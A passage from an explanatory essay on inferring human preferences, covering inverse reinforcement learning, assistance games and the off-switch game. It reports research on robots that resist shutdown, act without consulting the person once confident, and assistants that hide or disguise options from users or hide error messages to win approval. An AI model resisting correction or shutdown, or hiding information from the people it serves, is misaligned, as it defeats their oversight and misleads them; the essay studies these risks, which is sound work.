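| Picks whatever has the highest reward | 1 for exactly what she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
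| Ignores the reward function and returns π | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Picks whatever has the lowest reward | −1 for exactly what she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She always does the wrong thing |
| Reverses the sign of every reward, then plans as in the first row | Tea −3, coffee −2, nothing 0 | She hates tea most and aims for what she hates |

The last row works because two reversals cancel. If −p is the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then plans as p does, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. So for every sensible account of a person, an account in which the person wants exactly the opposite fits their behavior equally well.

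The choice matters once a robot acts on it. A robot that thinks Alice never makes a mistake has no reason to remind her to buy tea. One that thinks she wants nothing has no reason to do anything for her, and one that thinks she is always wrong will try to stop whatever she is about to do. Watching her in another kitchen doesn't help here, because the policy π already covers every kitchen. It did help when the observer had the right model and only the coffee machine's reliability was in question.

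Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They show that this preference doesn't single out the true pair:

1. Anyone who has a fitting pair can produce π by running the planner on the reward function. This takes a few extra lines of code, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c, where c is the length of those lines.
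2. Anyone who has π can write down the pairs in the second, third and fourth rows of the table with a few more lines. For each of them, K(pair) ≤ K(π) + c.
3. Putting the two together gives K(pair) ≤ K(p, R) + 2c for every fitting pair (p, R), including the true one. No fitting pair is more than a few lines shorter than these three.
4. Reversing both signs also takes only a few lines, so the pair in which she wants the opposite is about as simple as the true pair.

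The size of c depends on the programming language. The true pair could have the shortest program in a contrived language, but designing that language would require already knowing the true pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, so that a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their main reason is that a realistic planner has to contain many facts about human error, which a planner that never makes mistakes doesn't need. In one study, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture seems plausible, but their case doesn't depend on it, because simplicity can't pick out what Alice wants even if the true pair is only as complex as the absurd ones.

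"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that an observer must make some assumption about people's rationality, or about what they are likely to want, that doesn't come from the observations. The paper calls these normative assumptions and compares the result to David Hume's argument that statements about what ought to be don't follow from statements about what is.

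### Where the missing assumption could come from

People often infer each other's wants, and nobody watching Alice would conclude that she wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Their theorem also applies to human observers, so people who agree about when someone has made a mistake must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A natural explanation is that people have similar minds. Someone who sees Alice reach for an empty tin knows what it is like to make that mistake. Designers can build such assumptions into a program, as they did with temptation and false belief in the one that watched the walkers.

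Human judgment would easily rule out the absurd pairs, but it is less reliable in close cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People would probably disagree about Bob's smoking too.

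An observer could also start with tasks in which the person's aim is obvious. If Alice is playing chess, she almost certainly wants to win, so the observer can treat her bad moves as errors and learn what kind of errors she makes. The observer can then allow for similar errors in the kitchen. This requires the outside assumptions that she wants to win and that she plans in much the same way in both places. The second assumption is doubtful because people have task-specific habits and rules of thumb.

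Evidence about how a person decides, as well as what she does, might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if he holds one particular pair, and she calls when he bets confidently. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he must have the pair. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and the call fits both. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But that works only if the names in the code accurately describe what each part does, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

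The theorem still applies if the observer simply asks Alice what she wants, because her answer is also behaviour. A planner that always does the wrong thing would also say the wrong thing. Her words become evidence once the observer assumes that she usually means them. Steinhardt and Evans discuss giving more weight to choices that people make after long thought or expert advice, which similarly requires assuming that those choices better reflect what people want. These assumptions are reasonable, and much weaker than assuming that people always choose well.

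Some researchers hope to derive the errors from a theory instead. On this view, many biases are sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and computing power, so an observer who knew those limits could work out which errors to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard in practice. They add that the approach treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

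### Learning the errors from data

A program might learn a person's biases instead of being given a list of them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people with known biases. Some were impatient, some could see only a few steps ahead, and others overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would work. To show why the choice of bias matters, they describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If a program attributes the missed deadline to impatience rather than poor forecasting, it may infer that he enjoys writing late into the night, and a machine trying to help him might then delete the draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

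Their program represents the planner as a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Training can either adjust the network to fit the behaviour or hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function. To avoid the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and tried two further assumptions. In one version, the program first learned the planner from tasks with known reward functions. In the other, it assumed that the person was close to optimal, but training could move the planner away from that starting point. Without either of these further assumptions, the program could still have inferred that a perfectly rational person was trying to get as little reward as possible.

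Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network only approximates a planner, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit, even when the program was given some of the rewards. An exact planner with a slightly wrong theory of human error did better. Shah and colleagues expected their method to improve as planning networks did. In the meantime, they recommended a compromise in which designers build in what psychologists know about bias and the program learns the rest from data.

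A program with the right theory of a person's errors may learn more from that person than from someone who makes no errors. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with many kinds of fault by altering one part of Bellman's equation at a time. For example, they created optimists by inflating the probability of good outcomes, and short-sighted people by shortening the planning horizon. They then gave a program the correct model of each person and measured how much probability it assigned to the true reward function.

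In 20 small random environments, every fault except a bias in how people weigh gains against losses had some setting at which the program learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. Strong optimism was the most informative. The program learns more in these cases because the person's behaviour varies more with what they want. In a driving simulation, a rational driver merged and stayed in lane whether or not she liked speed. A short-sighted driver did that only if she preferred to go slowly, and otherwise began to overtake on the right. Alice's doughnut is informative for the same reason. If she had walked on to the café, the observer would have had no upper limit on how much she valued it.

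This is encouraging, but many settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones, and nobody can choose how optimistic a real person is. The advantage also depends on a correct model of the person. Chan and colleagues found that a program that treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. They score a belief by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth, so lower is better. The robot in Alice's kitchen scored 0.7 before it saw anything and about 10 after five mornings of coffee. A program that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed the person was merely noisy.

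All of these people were simulated, because checking an inferred reward function requires knowing the true one. With a real person, researchers throughout the field can find the true one only by inferring it from what the person does or says. Chan and colleagues point out that this method would never show an experimenter that their theory of human error was wrong.

### Which wrong models still give the right answer?

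No behavioural model will describe people exactly, so it matters how wrong a model can be before it misleads. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data. They tested whether the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true reward function and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

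The model in which people always act optimally is not robust to any misspecification, even on the easier test. On that test, the Boltzmann model still gives the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often, whatever the exact probabilities. If Alice has tea on 60 mornings in 100, coffee on 30 and water on 10, an observer can work out that tea is her best option without knowing why she sometimes has something else.

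The condition fails when the person's most frequent choice isn't the best one. Alice most often chooses coffee because there is no tea, and the woman with the tedious task doesn't do it on eight days out of nine. On the stricter test, the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models tolerate only a mistake about how random the person is, which is set by β in the Boltzmann model.

None of the three models is robust to a mistake about the discount factor or the transition probabilities, on either test. Skalse and Abate were surprised by the result for the discount factor, because researchers often choose its value more or less arbitrarily. The robot that believes the tin contains tea is mistaken about the transition probabilities, since it is wrong about what would happen if Alice opened the tin.

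These results concern exact matches, and Skalse and Abate presume that a small mistake about the discount factor or the transition probabilities would do little damage. That is probably true of a program that prefers simple, moderate reward functions, but it isn't guaranteed. An observer who overestimates the coffee machine's reliability by one percentage point could infer the extreme values for coffee and a jam described earlier, and a robot that used those values with the correct reliability would keep Alice away from the machine.

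### Someone who is still learning

All of these models assume that the person's policy stays the same while the observer watches. But people are often still finding out what they like. A new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers, and a program that treats the early choices as settled preferences will recommend the wrong films. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from the actions of someone who is still learning. The learner sees the reward for each action, while the observer sees only the actions and has to keep estimating the reward function.

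They consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner makes mistakes whose average cost falls to zero. If R(aₜ) is the reward for her action on day t, and a* is the best action, her regret after T days is

T × R(a*) − [ R(a₁) + R(a₂) + … + R(a_T) ]

She is a no-regret learner if this total grows more slowly than T. The total can keep growing, and she can learn by any method.

An observer can do almost as well as such a learner by copying her with a day's delay. Each day, it assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she did the day before and 0 to everything else. Suppose Alice starts a job at an office with a new drinks machine, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. A robot that orders for itself by this rule has to guess on the first day, so it can lose at most 1. After that, it repeats each of her choices one day late, including her mistakes. Its total regret is therefore at most 1 more than hers,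 and its average regret also falls to zero. With several states, the robot has to guess once in each, so its total regret is at most hers plus the number of states.

By copying Alice, the robot learns her best action but not how much she values the others. Suppose there are three drinks and Alice orders coffee every day from the start. She would have no regret if coffee were worth 1 and the others 0, or if all three were worth a third. The robot sees the same behaviour in both cases, so it must make the same estimates, which can't be close to both reward functions. If the coffee runs out, it won't know whether to bring her tea. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any estimation method, there is some no-regret learner for which the error doesn't shrink, however long the observer watches.

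The other learner is Boltzmann-rational about her current estimate of the rewards, and that estimate approaches the truth over time. Because she still occasionally chooses worse drinks, her choices give the observer information about all of them. The observer calculates how often she has taken each action, as a share of the total, and applies the Boltzmann formula in reverse to these shares. Her early choices, made when her estimate was poor, distort the shares, but they make up less and less of the record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the observer knows β and the learner has tried every action at least once, the average error in the estimated rewards falls towards zero with high probability. The guarantee is weaker when she takes some actions very rarely, and it covers the rewards only up to a constant added to all of them.

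Their results are the same whether there is one state or many:

| What the observer tries to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| An action as good as her best one | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| How often she will choose each action once she has learned | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The value of every action | Impossible in general | Proved possible |

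Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can recover every value from a Boltzmann learner, but they only conjecture that it can recover the best action. With a single state, a version of the conjecture follows from what they prove. If every estimate is within e of the true value, the action that looks best is at most 2e worse than the best one. The conjectured guarantees are stronger because they would not weaken when the learner neglects some of her options. They have no method that achieves these guarantees, but they show that a method that recovered the learner's choice probabilities would also recover her best action.

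Both models assume that the person eventually learns. The no-regret learner's mistakes become negligible on average, and the Boltzmann learner comes to know what every action is worth to her, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that most people don't learn that much. Neither model fits someone who puts off the same tedious task every month for thirty years and regrets it each time.

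## How can a machine act on a person's values without making them its own?

The observers described so far mostly watch first and act later. A robot in Alice's kitchen has to bring her something this morning while still unsure what she likes, and what it brings will affect what it learns. The assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), treats learning and helping as one problem.

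### The rules of the game

An assistance game is a Markov decision process with two players, a human and a robot, who both see the state. The next state depends on both their actions, and both receive the human's reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where θ again stands for what the human wants. Both also know the prior P₀(s, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and θ.

Only the human knows θ, which stays the same throughout the game. On each turn, both players act, and each sees what the other did. The robot can base its actions on everything the two of them have done so far.

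The robot therefore keeps a belief, b(θ), which gives a probability to each thing the human might want. After each human action, it updates the belief as in Bayesian IRL, using Bayes' rule and a behavioural model. The robot's objective is a separate formula. It chooses its actions to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

averaged over θ according to its belief. If Alice pushes away a cup of coffee, the belief changes, and so may the robot's best action, but the objective doesn't.

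A program that runs IRL and then optimises the result behaves differently from a robot in an assistance game. Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that Alice wants coffee today and a 40 per cent chance that she wants tea. The right drink is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 1. A program that settles on the most probable reward function now has the goal of getting her coffee. Under that function, making coffee is worth 10 and asking first is worth 9, so it never asks. In the assistance game, making coffee straight away is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, while asking first is worth 10 − 1, or 9, so the robot asks. If it were 95 per cent sure that she wanted coffee, making it straight away would be worth 9.5, and the robot would do so without asking.

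The difference shrinks once the robot can learn nothing more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot working alone after a lesson should maximise the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. Running IRL and optimising the result is reasonable at that stage, provided the result is this average and not a single best guess.

### Two staples or one of each

The office-supplies example shows why a person might want to behave differently when a robot is learning from her. Alice makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, and then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

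If Alice ignored the robot, she would make two of whichever item she preferred, and would have reason to make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this behavior an expert demonstration. A robot that expects an expert demonstration will infer from two staples that θ is below 0.5, or 0.25 on average, and will make 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it will infer that θ is 0.5 and make 50 of each.

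Suppose θ is really 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples:

| Alice makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. This proves the paper's theorem that the best way to teach a robot expecting expert demonstrations may be to give it something else.

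The same arithmetic shows when she should make one of each. That choice leads to a total of 51 whatever θ is, while two staples lead to 92(1 − θ) and two paperclips to 92θ. One of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. A robot that knows she reasons this way will still infer from one of each that θ is 0.5 on average, and will still make 50 of each, so neither has a reason to change policy. Game theorists call such a pair of policies an equilibrium.

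Teaching raises the total only slightly here, from 69 to about 69.3 when averaged over every possible θ, because most people's preferences are strong enough for the robot to get them right without it.

### A longer route that teaches more

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a larger problem, in which a simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot learns from this by maximum-entropy IRL, then starts again from a random square and has to collect as much reward as it can on its own.

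One simulated human gave expert demonstrations, going straight to the best spot on the grid and staying there. The other was a teacher that knew how the robot learned. It chose the route that maximised

(reward of the route) − η × (distance between the route's features and the expected features)²

where the expected features are what the robot would predict, on average, from someone who wanted what the teacher wanted, and η sets how much teaching counts against collecting reward. In the grid that the paper illustrates, the teacher visited both of the good spots, and the robot's picture of the rewards came out much closer to the truth.

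The researchers compared the two demonstrators on 500 randomly chosen sets of reward parameters, with rewards built from either 3 or 10 features. In both cases, the robot lost less reward and estimated the rewards more accurately after a lesson from the teacher. The teacher's advantage in accuracy was larger with 3 features, probably because there was less to teach. A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot expected its teacher to be, and an intermediate setting worked best. As in the earlier example of coffee, tea and water, perfect choices would fit too many reward functions, and random choices would fit all of them.

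Both players were programs, so the experiment shows that teaching would help, but not that people teach this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do expect experienced users to start teaching, and they warn designers that these users will violate the assumption of expert demonstration that most IRL relies on.

### From two players to one

Finding the best pair of policies looks very hard. When two players each know things that the other doesn't, the computation can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. The assistance game is easier because the human has only one secret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn it into a problem with a single decision-maker:

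1. Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ.
2. On each turn, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists what to do for every possible θ.
3. The human looks up her own θ in the rule and acts. The coordinator sees the action and updates its belief about θ.
4. Only the coordinator now makes decisions, and the number of hidden states is just the number of world states times the number of possible θs.

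The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker can't see the whole state and acts on a belief about it. There is therefore always a best pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember everything Alice has done.

The problem is still large. If Alice has 3 actions and might want any of 20 things, the coordinator has about 3.5 billion rules to choose from on every turn. In real life, no one can give Alice a rule to follow, either. Designers usually assume a fixed model of her behaviour instead, which makes her part of the environment and leaves only the robot's policy to work out.

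### Building a house from someone else's plan

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the video game Minecraft. A player builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, and the assistant tries to help. Most earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, while this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Each correct change to the blocks adds 1 point to the score the player and assistant share, and each mistake subtracts 1.

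The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. An assistant that doesn't yet know the plan gets most blocks wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. They then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. With this and some further tuning, it built about 7 per cent of the house. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the player from placing blocks so that it can place them itself. This repeats the coffee problem, because the intended goal is for the house to get built, but the altered reward makes it matter who builds it.

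Their own program separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. A search procedure, adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero, then uses those predictions to test possible sequences of moves. With a simulated player, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house. The player needed 158 actions instead of 200, and together they finished more of the house than the player did alone.

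To build the simulated player, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight behavioural models with recordings of real people. After five minutes, the real people had finished 42 per cent of the house. Models that chose nearly optimal actions had finished at least 96 per cent, and they predicted individual actions badly. A model that only imitated the recordings had finished 17 per cent. The researchers chose a mixture of imitation and planning, which finished 44 per cent.

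Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants, in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of the new assistant at 3.1, an experienced human helper at 4.0, and a program fine-tuned to imitate a human helper at 1.7. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They were impressed that it would remove similar blocks after they broke one or two wrong ones.

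This is good evidence that an assistance game can work with real people on a problem of some size, though the study was small and did not include an assistant trained by the full process that companies use for chatbots. Training was also easier in Minecraft because the researchers could score each block against the blueprint of the house, and nobody has an equivalent blueprint for what Alice wants.

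### When to ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation with a language assistant as an assistance game. Its program, REVOIR, prompts a language model for several guesses about what the user means and weights each one by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much that answer would improve its action. If the improvement is worth more than the user's trouble, it asks the question. This is the same calculation as in the example of Alice's drink, but a language model supplies the numbers.

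In a test on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did better than an assistant that always asked.

The program also asked less when users could easily correct it afterwards. In the kitchen example, suppose Alice can exchange a wrong drink for the right one, but doing so lowers the value of the result from 10 to 8. Making coffee is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8, or 9.2, which is more than the 9 from asking first. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging when a question would help, and they asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned. The users in these tests were language models, so how well the program estimates a real person's patience is still unknown.

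### An assistant that hides things for her benefit

In the 2016 game, both players see the whole state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study what happens when they don't. The assistant still has no wants of its own, so one might expect it never to hide anything from the person it serves.

An assistant sometimes has a good reason to be open. Suppose it tries to install software that Alice needs for an experiment, and the installation works half the time. A successful experiment is worth 1 to her, and one that fails because the software is missing is worth −2. If error messages are hidden, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If they are shown, she runs it only when the software is installed, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore switches on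 the error messages. By contrast, earlier research found that an assistant trained to win people's approval can gain by hiding them.

But Emmons and colleagues also find three situations in which the best assistant does hide or distort what the person sees:

- **It knows something it can't tell her.** Alice asks for a list of ten versions of a program, and the assistant can see which ones will work on her computer. If it has no way to tell her, it does best to delete the others from the list.
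- **It wants to know what she prefers.** Alice is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose between an ordinary computer and one built around graphics chips on her behalf. By making one of the two look like a graphics machine, it can learn from her choice which kind she likes.
- **She makes mistakes.** Alice has to pick one of two settings. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual would tell her the exact values, while a short summary would tell her only which is better. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β at 1, the summary earns her 3.93 on average and the manual 3.86, because she often errs when the difference is only 1.

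The first reason disappears if the assistant can tell her what it knows, and the second if she can tell it what she likes. These remedies assume that talking takes no time or effort and that each understands the other. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this will always hold in practice. The third reason can remain even when neither has anything to tell the other. But it depends on the Boltzmann model describing her mistakes correctly, and an assistant with a wrong model could keep the manual from her for no benefit.

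The researchers also simulated a person choosing among five products with some qualities that only the assistant could see. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant got the best results by hiding four of the products, which meant making the choice itself. When the assistant had no extra information, hiding products only did harm.

Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because someone who knows the assistant's policy can allow for it and still form accurate beliefs. But someone who doesn't know the policy and is choosing between two computers, one of them disguised, has been misled. A shared reward function determines whose wants count, but it doesn't by itself make the assistant candid.

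### What the game asks of the computer and the person

The oldest objection is that this approach takes too much computation. Better algorithms have made the original game exponentially easier to solve, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that planning over beliefs is still too slow for a robot to do while it works. If both players have private information, as in the game that Emmons and colleagues study, finding the best pair of policies is again as hard as the general problem.

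Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study assistance games in which the human and the assistant play many short rounds, and the human's preference may differ each time. With 10 possible preferences, 4 human actions and 5 assistant actions, there are more than 650 million pairs of human and assistant policies. The paper's algorithms avoid searching through all of these pairs, and in the long run earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe.

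That limit concerns the worst case, and the Minecraft assistant was useful without any guarantee. The conditions behind the 63 per cent seem more restrictive than the figure itself. The human must also follow a learning algorithm, one that plans for both players and rarely changes its plan, so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant must see how much reward each round produced. The preferences must not depend on what happened in earlier rounds, which excludes an assistant whose help gradually changes what the person likes.

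The prior can also cause errors, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability that starts at zero. In the office-supplies game, more items are better than fewer under every θ. If Alice would really prefer an empty desk, no θ represents her, and the robot will make at least 90 staples or paperclips anyway. She can't correct this by demonstration, because each of her actions also makes two items. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no trustworthy prior over what users intend, so they let a language model propose the possibilities, which helps only if the right one is among them.

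*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. This objection is weak when the person is a player with a blueprint in front of her, but much stronger when she is deciding whether to change careers, since she may not have settled preferences for the assistant to discover. The paper also argues that assistance games turn a description of how people behave into a rule for how machines should behave. The designer does take that step, but does so by openly choosing the machine's objective, and the machine would need some objective anyway.

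People may also not follow the equilibrium policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players to follow an agreed policy is infeasible in reality. This does no harm in the office-supplies game, because the robot responds to an expert and a teacher in the same way. It could do harm on the grid, where a robot that expects a teacher to show it every good spot will infer that the places she skipped aren't worth visiting. If she was only taking the shortest route to her favourite, the robot will undervalue the rest. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes that other researchers have doubted for this reason whether robots should interpret people's actions as lessons.

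Laidlaw and colleagues deal with this by using recordings to learn how people actually play. In their tests, assistants trained with the nearly optimal human models did worst when paired with the other human models, so the recordings helped. The recordings came from only five people, all building houses.

### A planner that leaves its beliefs alone

A designer can also separate inference from action more strictly. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes agents that use two models of the world. The agent learns one from observation, then builds a second that deliberately differs from the real world. It works out which action would be best in the second model and takes that action in the real world. In one of his designs, people can revise the agent's reward function through a terminal, and the second model suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate their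 revisions.

The same idea could apply to Alice's drinks. One component would infer what she wants, and another would plan as if that belief would never change. If the belief is 60 per cent for coffee, making coffee is worth 6. Asking first is worth only 5, because a question subtracts 1 and the planner counts no benefit from the answer. This robot places no value on finding out what Alice likes, so it never asks on its own initiative, however unsure it is. It also has no reason to disguise a computer to find out.

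REVOIR and the Minecraft assistant lie somewhere in between. Both have separate parts for inferring the goal and choosing an action, but when they plan, they simulate how their beliefs will change. This gives an assistant a reason to ask questions, but it could also give it a reason to stage a false choice.

If the planner can't account for the benefit of asking a question, the designer has to specify when the robot should ask, for instance whenever its best guess has a probability below 80 per cent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise such thresholds because they ignore how much is at stake. A robot that was 85 per cent sure of its guess would bring Alice a biscuit without asking, which is fine, but it would also bring her heart medicine without asking, when a wrong guess could harm her.

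## Does uncertainty about a person's values keep a machine open to correction?

Suppose a robot sees Alice throw out newspapers every week and concludes that she wants old paper cleared off the kitchen table. Its designer has programmed it to store its best estimate of what she wants as its final goal. One morning it picks up a pile that includes her mother's letters, and she shouts at it to stop. The robot may work out that she wants to keep the letters, but its goal is now a clear table, whatever Alice wants. It can use what it learned only to predict that she may get in its way.

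Alice then reaches for the off switch. Even without a survival instinct, the robot has a reason to stop her, because it can't clear the table once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call a machine corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it reasons to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes this definition from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues.

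Russell and his colleagues proposed that uncertainty could make a machine corrigible. If a robot's goal is to give Alice what she wants, and it isn't sure what that is, then when she tries to switch it off, that is evidence that it was about to do something she would dislike.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to an assistance game in which the robot and the human each make one decision. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the human, and the robot has only a belief about U. If the robot is off, both get 0.

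Suppose clearing the pile is worth 10 to Alice if it is all rubbish and −20 if it contains letters. The robot gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and believes that Alice never misjudges a pile. Its options are worth:

- Clear the pile at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Propose it and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore waits. The same reasoning works for any belief about U. A perfect judge lets the action through when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Acting at once always yields U, and switching off always yields 0. Neither can beat waiting in any single case, so neither can beat it on average:

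E[ max(U, 0) ] ≥ max( E[U], 0 )

Waiting beats acting by the average loss that Alice prevents, which here is 0.4 × 20, or 8. It beats switching off by the average gain that she lets through, which is 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of the two, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. Even a robot that is 90 per cent sure the pile is rubbish will wait for a perfect judge, since acting is then worth 7 and waiting 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the decision-theory theorem that free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average.

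The argument works only if Alice's decision depends on what the action is worth to her. If she allowed the action with some fixed probability p, regardless of the pile, waiting would be worth p × E[U]. That always lies between 0 and E[U], so the robot would do at least as well by choosing the better of those two itself, and it would have no reason to leave the switch alone.

### A judge who makes mistakes

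Suppose Alice misjudges 30 per cent of piles. She now lets only 70 per cent of the rubbish go, and lets the robot throw away the letters 30 per cent of the time:

0.7 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.4 × (−20) = 4.2 − 2.4 = 1.8

That is still better than −2 or 0, so the robot waits. But if it is 90 per cent sure that the pile is rubbish, waiting for Alice is worth 6.3 − 0.6 = 5.7 and acting is worth 7, so it clears the table without asking. With these payoffs and Alice's error rate, the robot stops asking once its confidence passes about 82 per cent.

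People would sometimes want a machine that its user can't switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. They also prove that a robot certain of the reward has reason to wait only for a person who never errs. The robot that stored its estimate as its final goal is in this position. If it is certain that clearing the table is worth 10, waiting for Alice is worth only 7.

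These results assume a particular shape for the robot's belief and a particular pattern of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends them to any belief and any pattern of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

A designer who makes the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

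The robot can also misunderstand the person's answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) discusses an assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice is perfectly rational, she will say yes 90 per cent of the time, and those bookings will be worth 45 on average, so asking her is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. The assistant therefore does better by booking without asking if it misunderstands her answer, whether yes or no, more than about 1.2 per cent of the time.

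Neth also questions whether a machine would always value the information. The theorem about free information assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may prefer to decline the information, because evidence can mislead. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real machine can only approximate it. Neth argues that if an agent has any chance of updating wrongly, there is some decision for which it should refuse free information. This defeats the claim that deference is guaranteed, but it doesn't show that the off-switch decision would often be such a case.

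### When the robot knows something Alice doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that a robot may avoid its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational.

In their example, Alice wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has some code that works on just one version, and only the assistant can see which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

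| Alice's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

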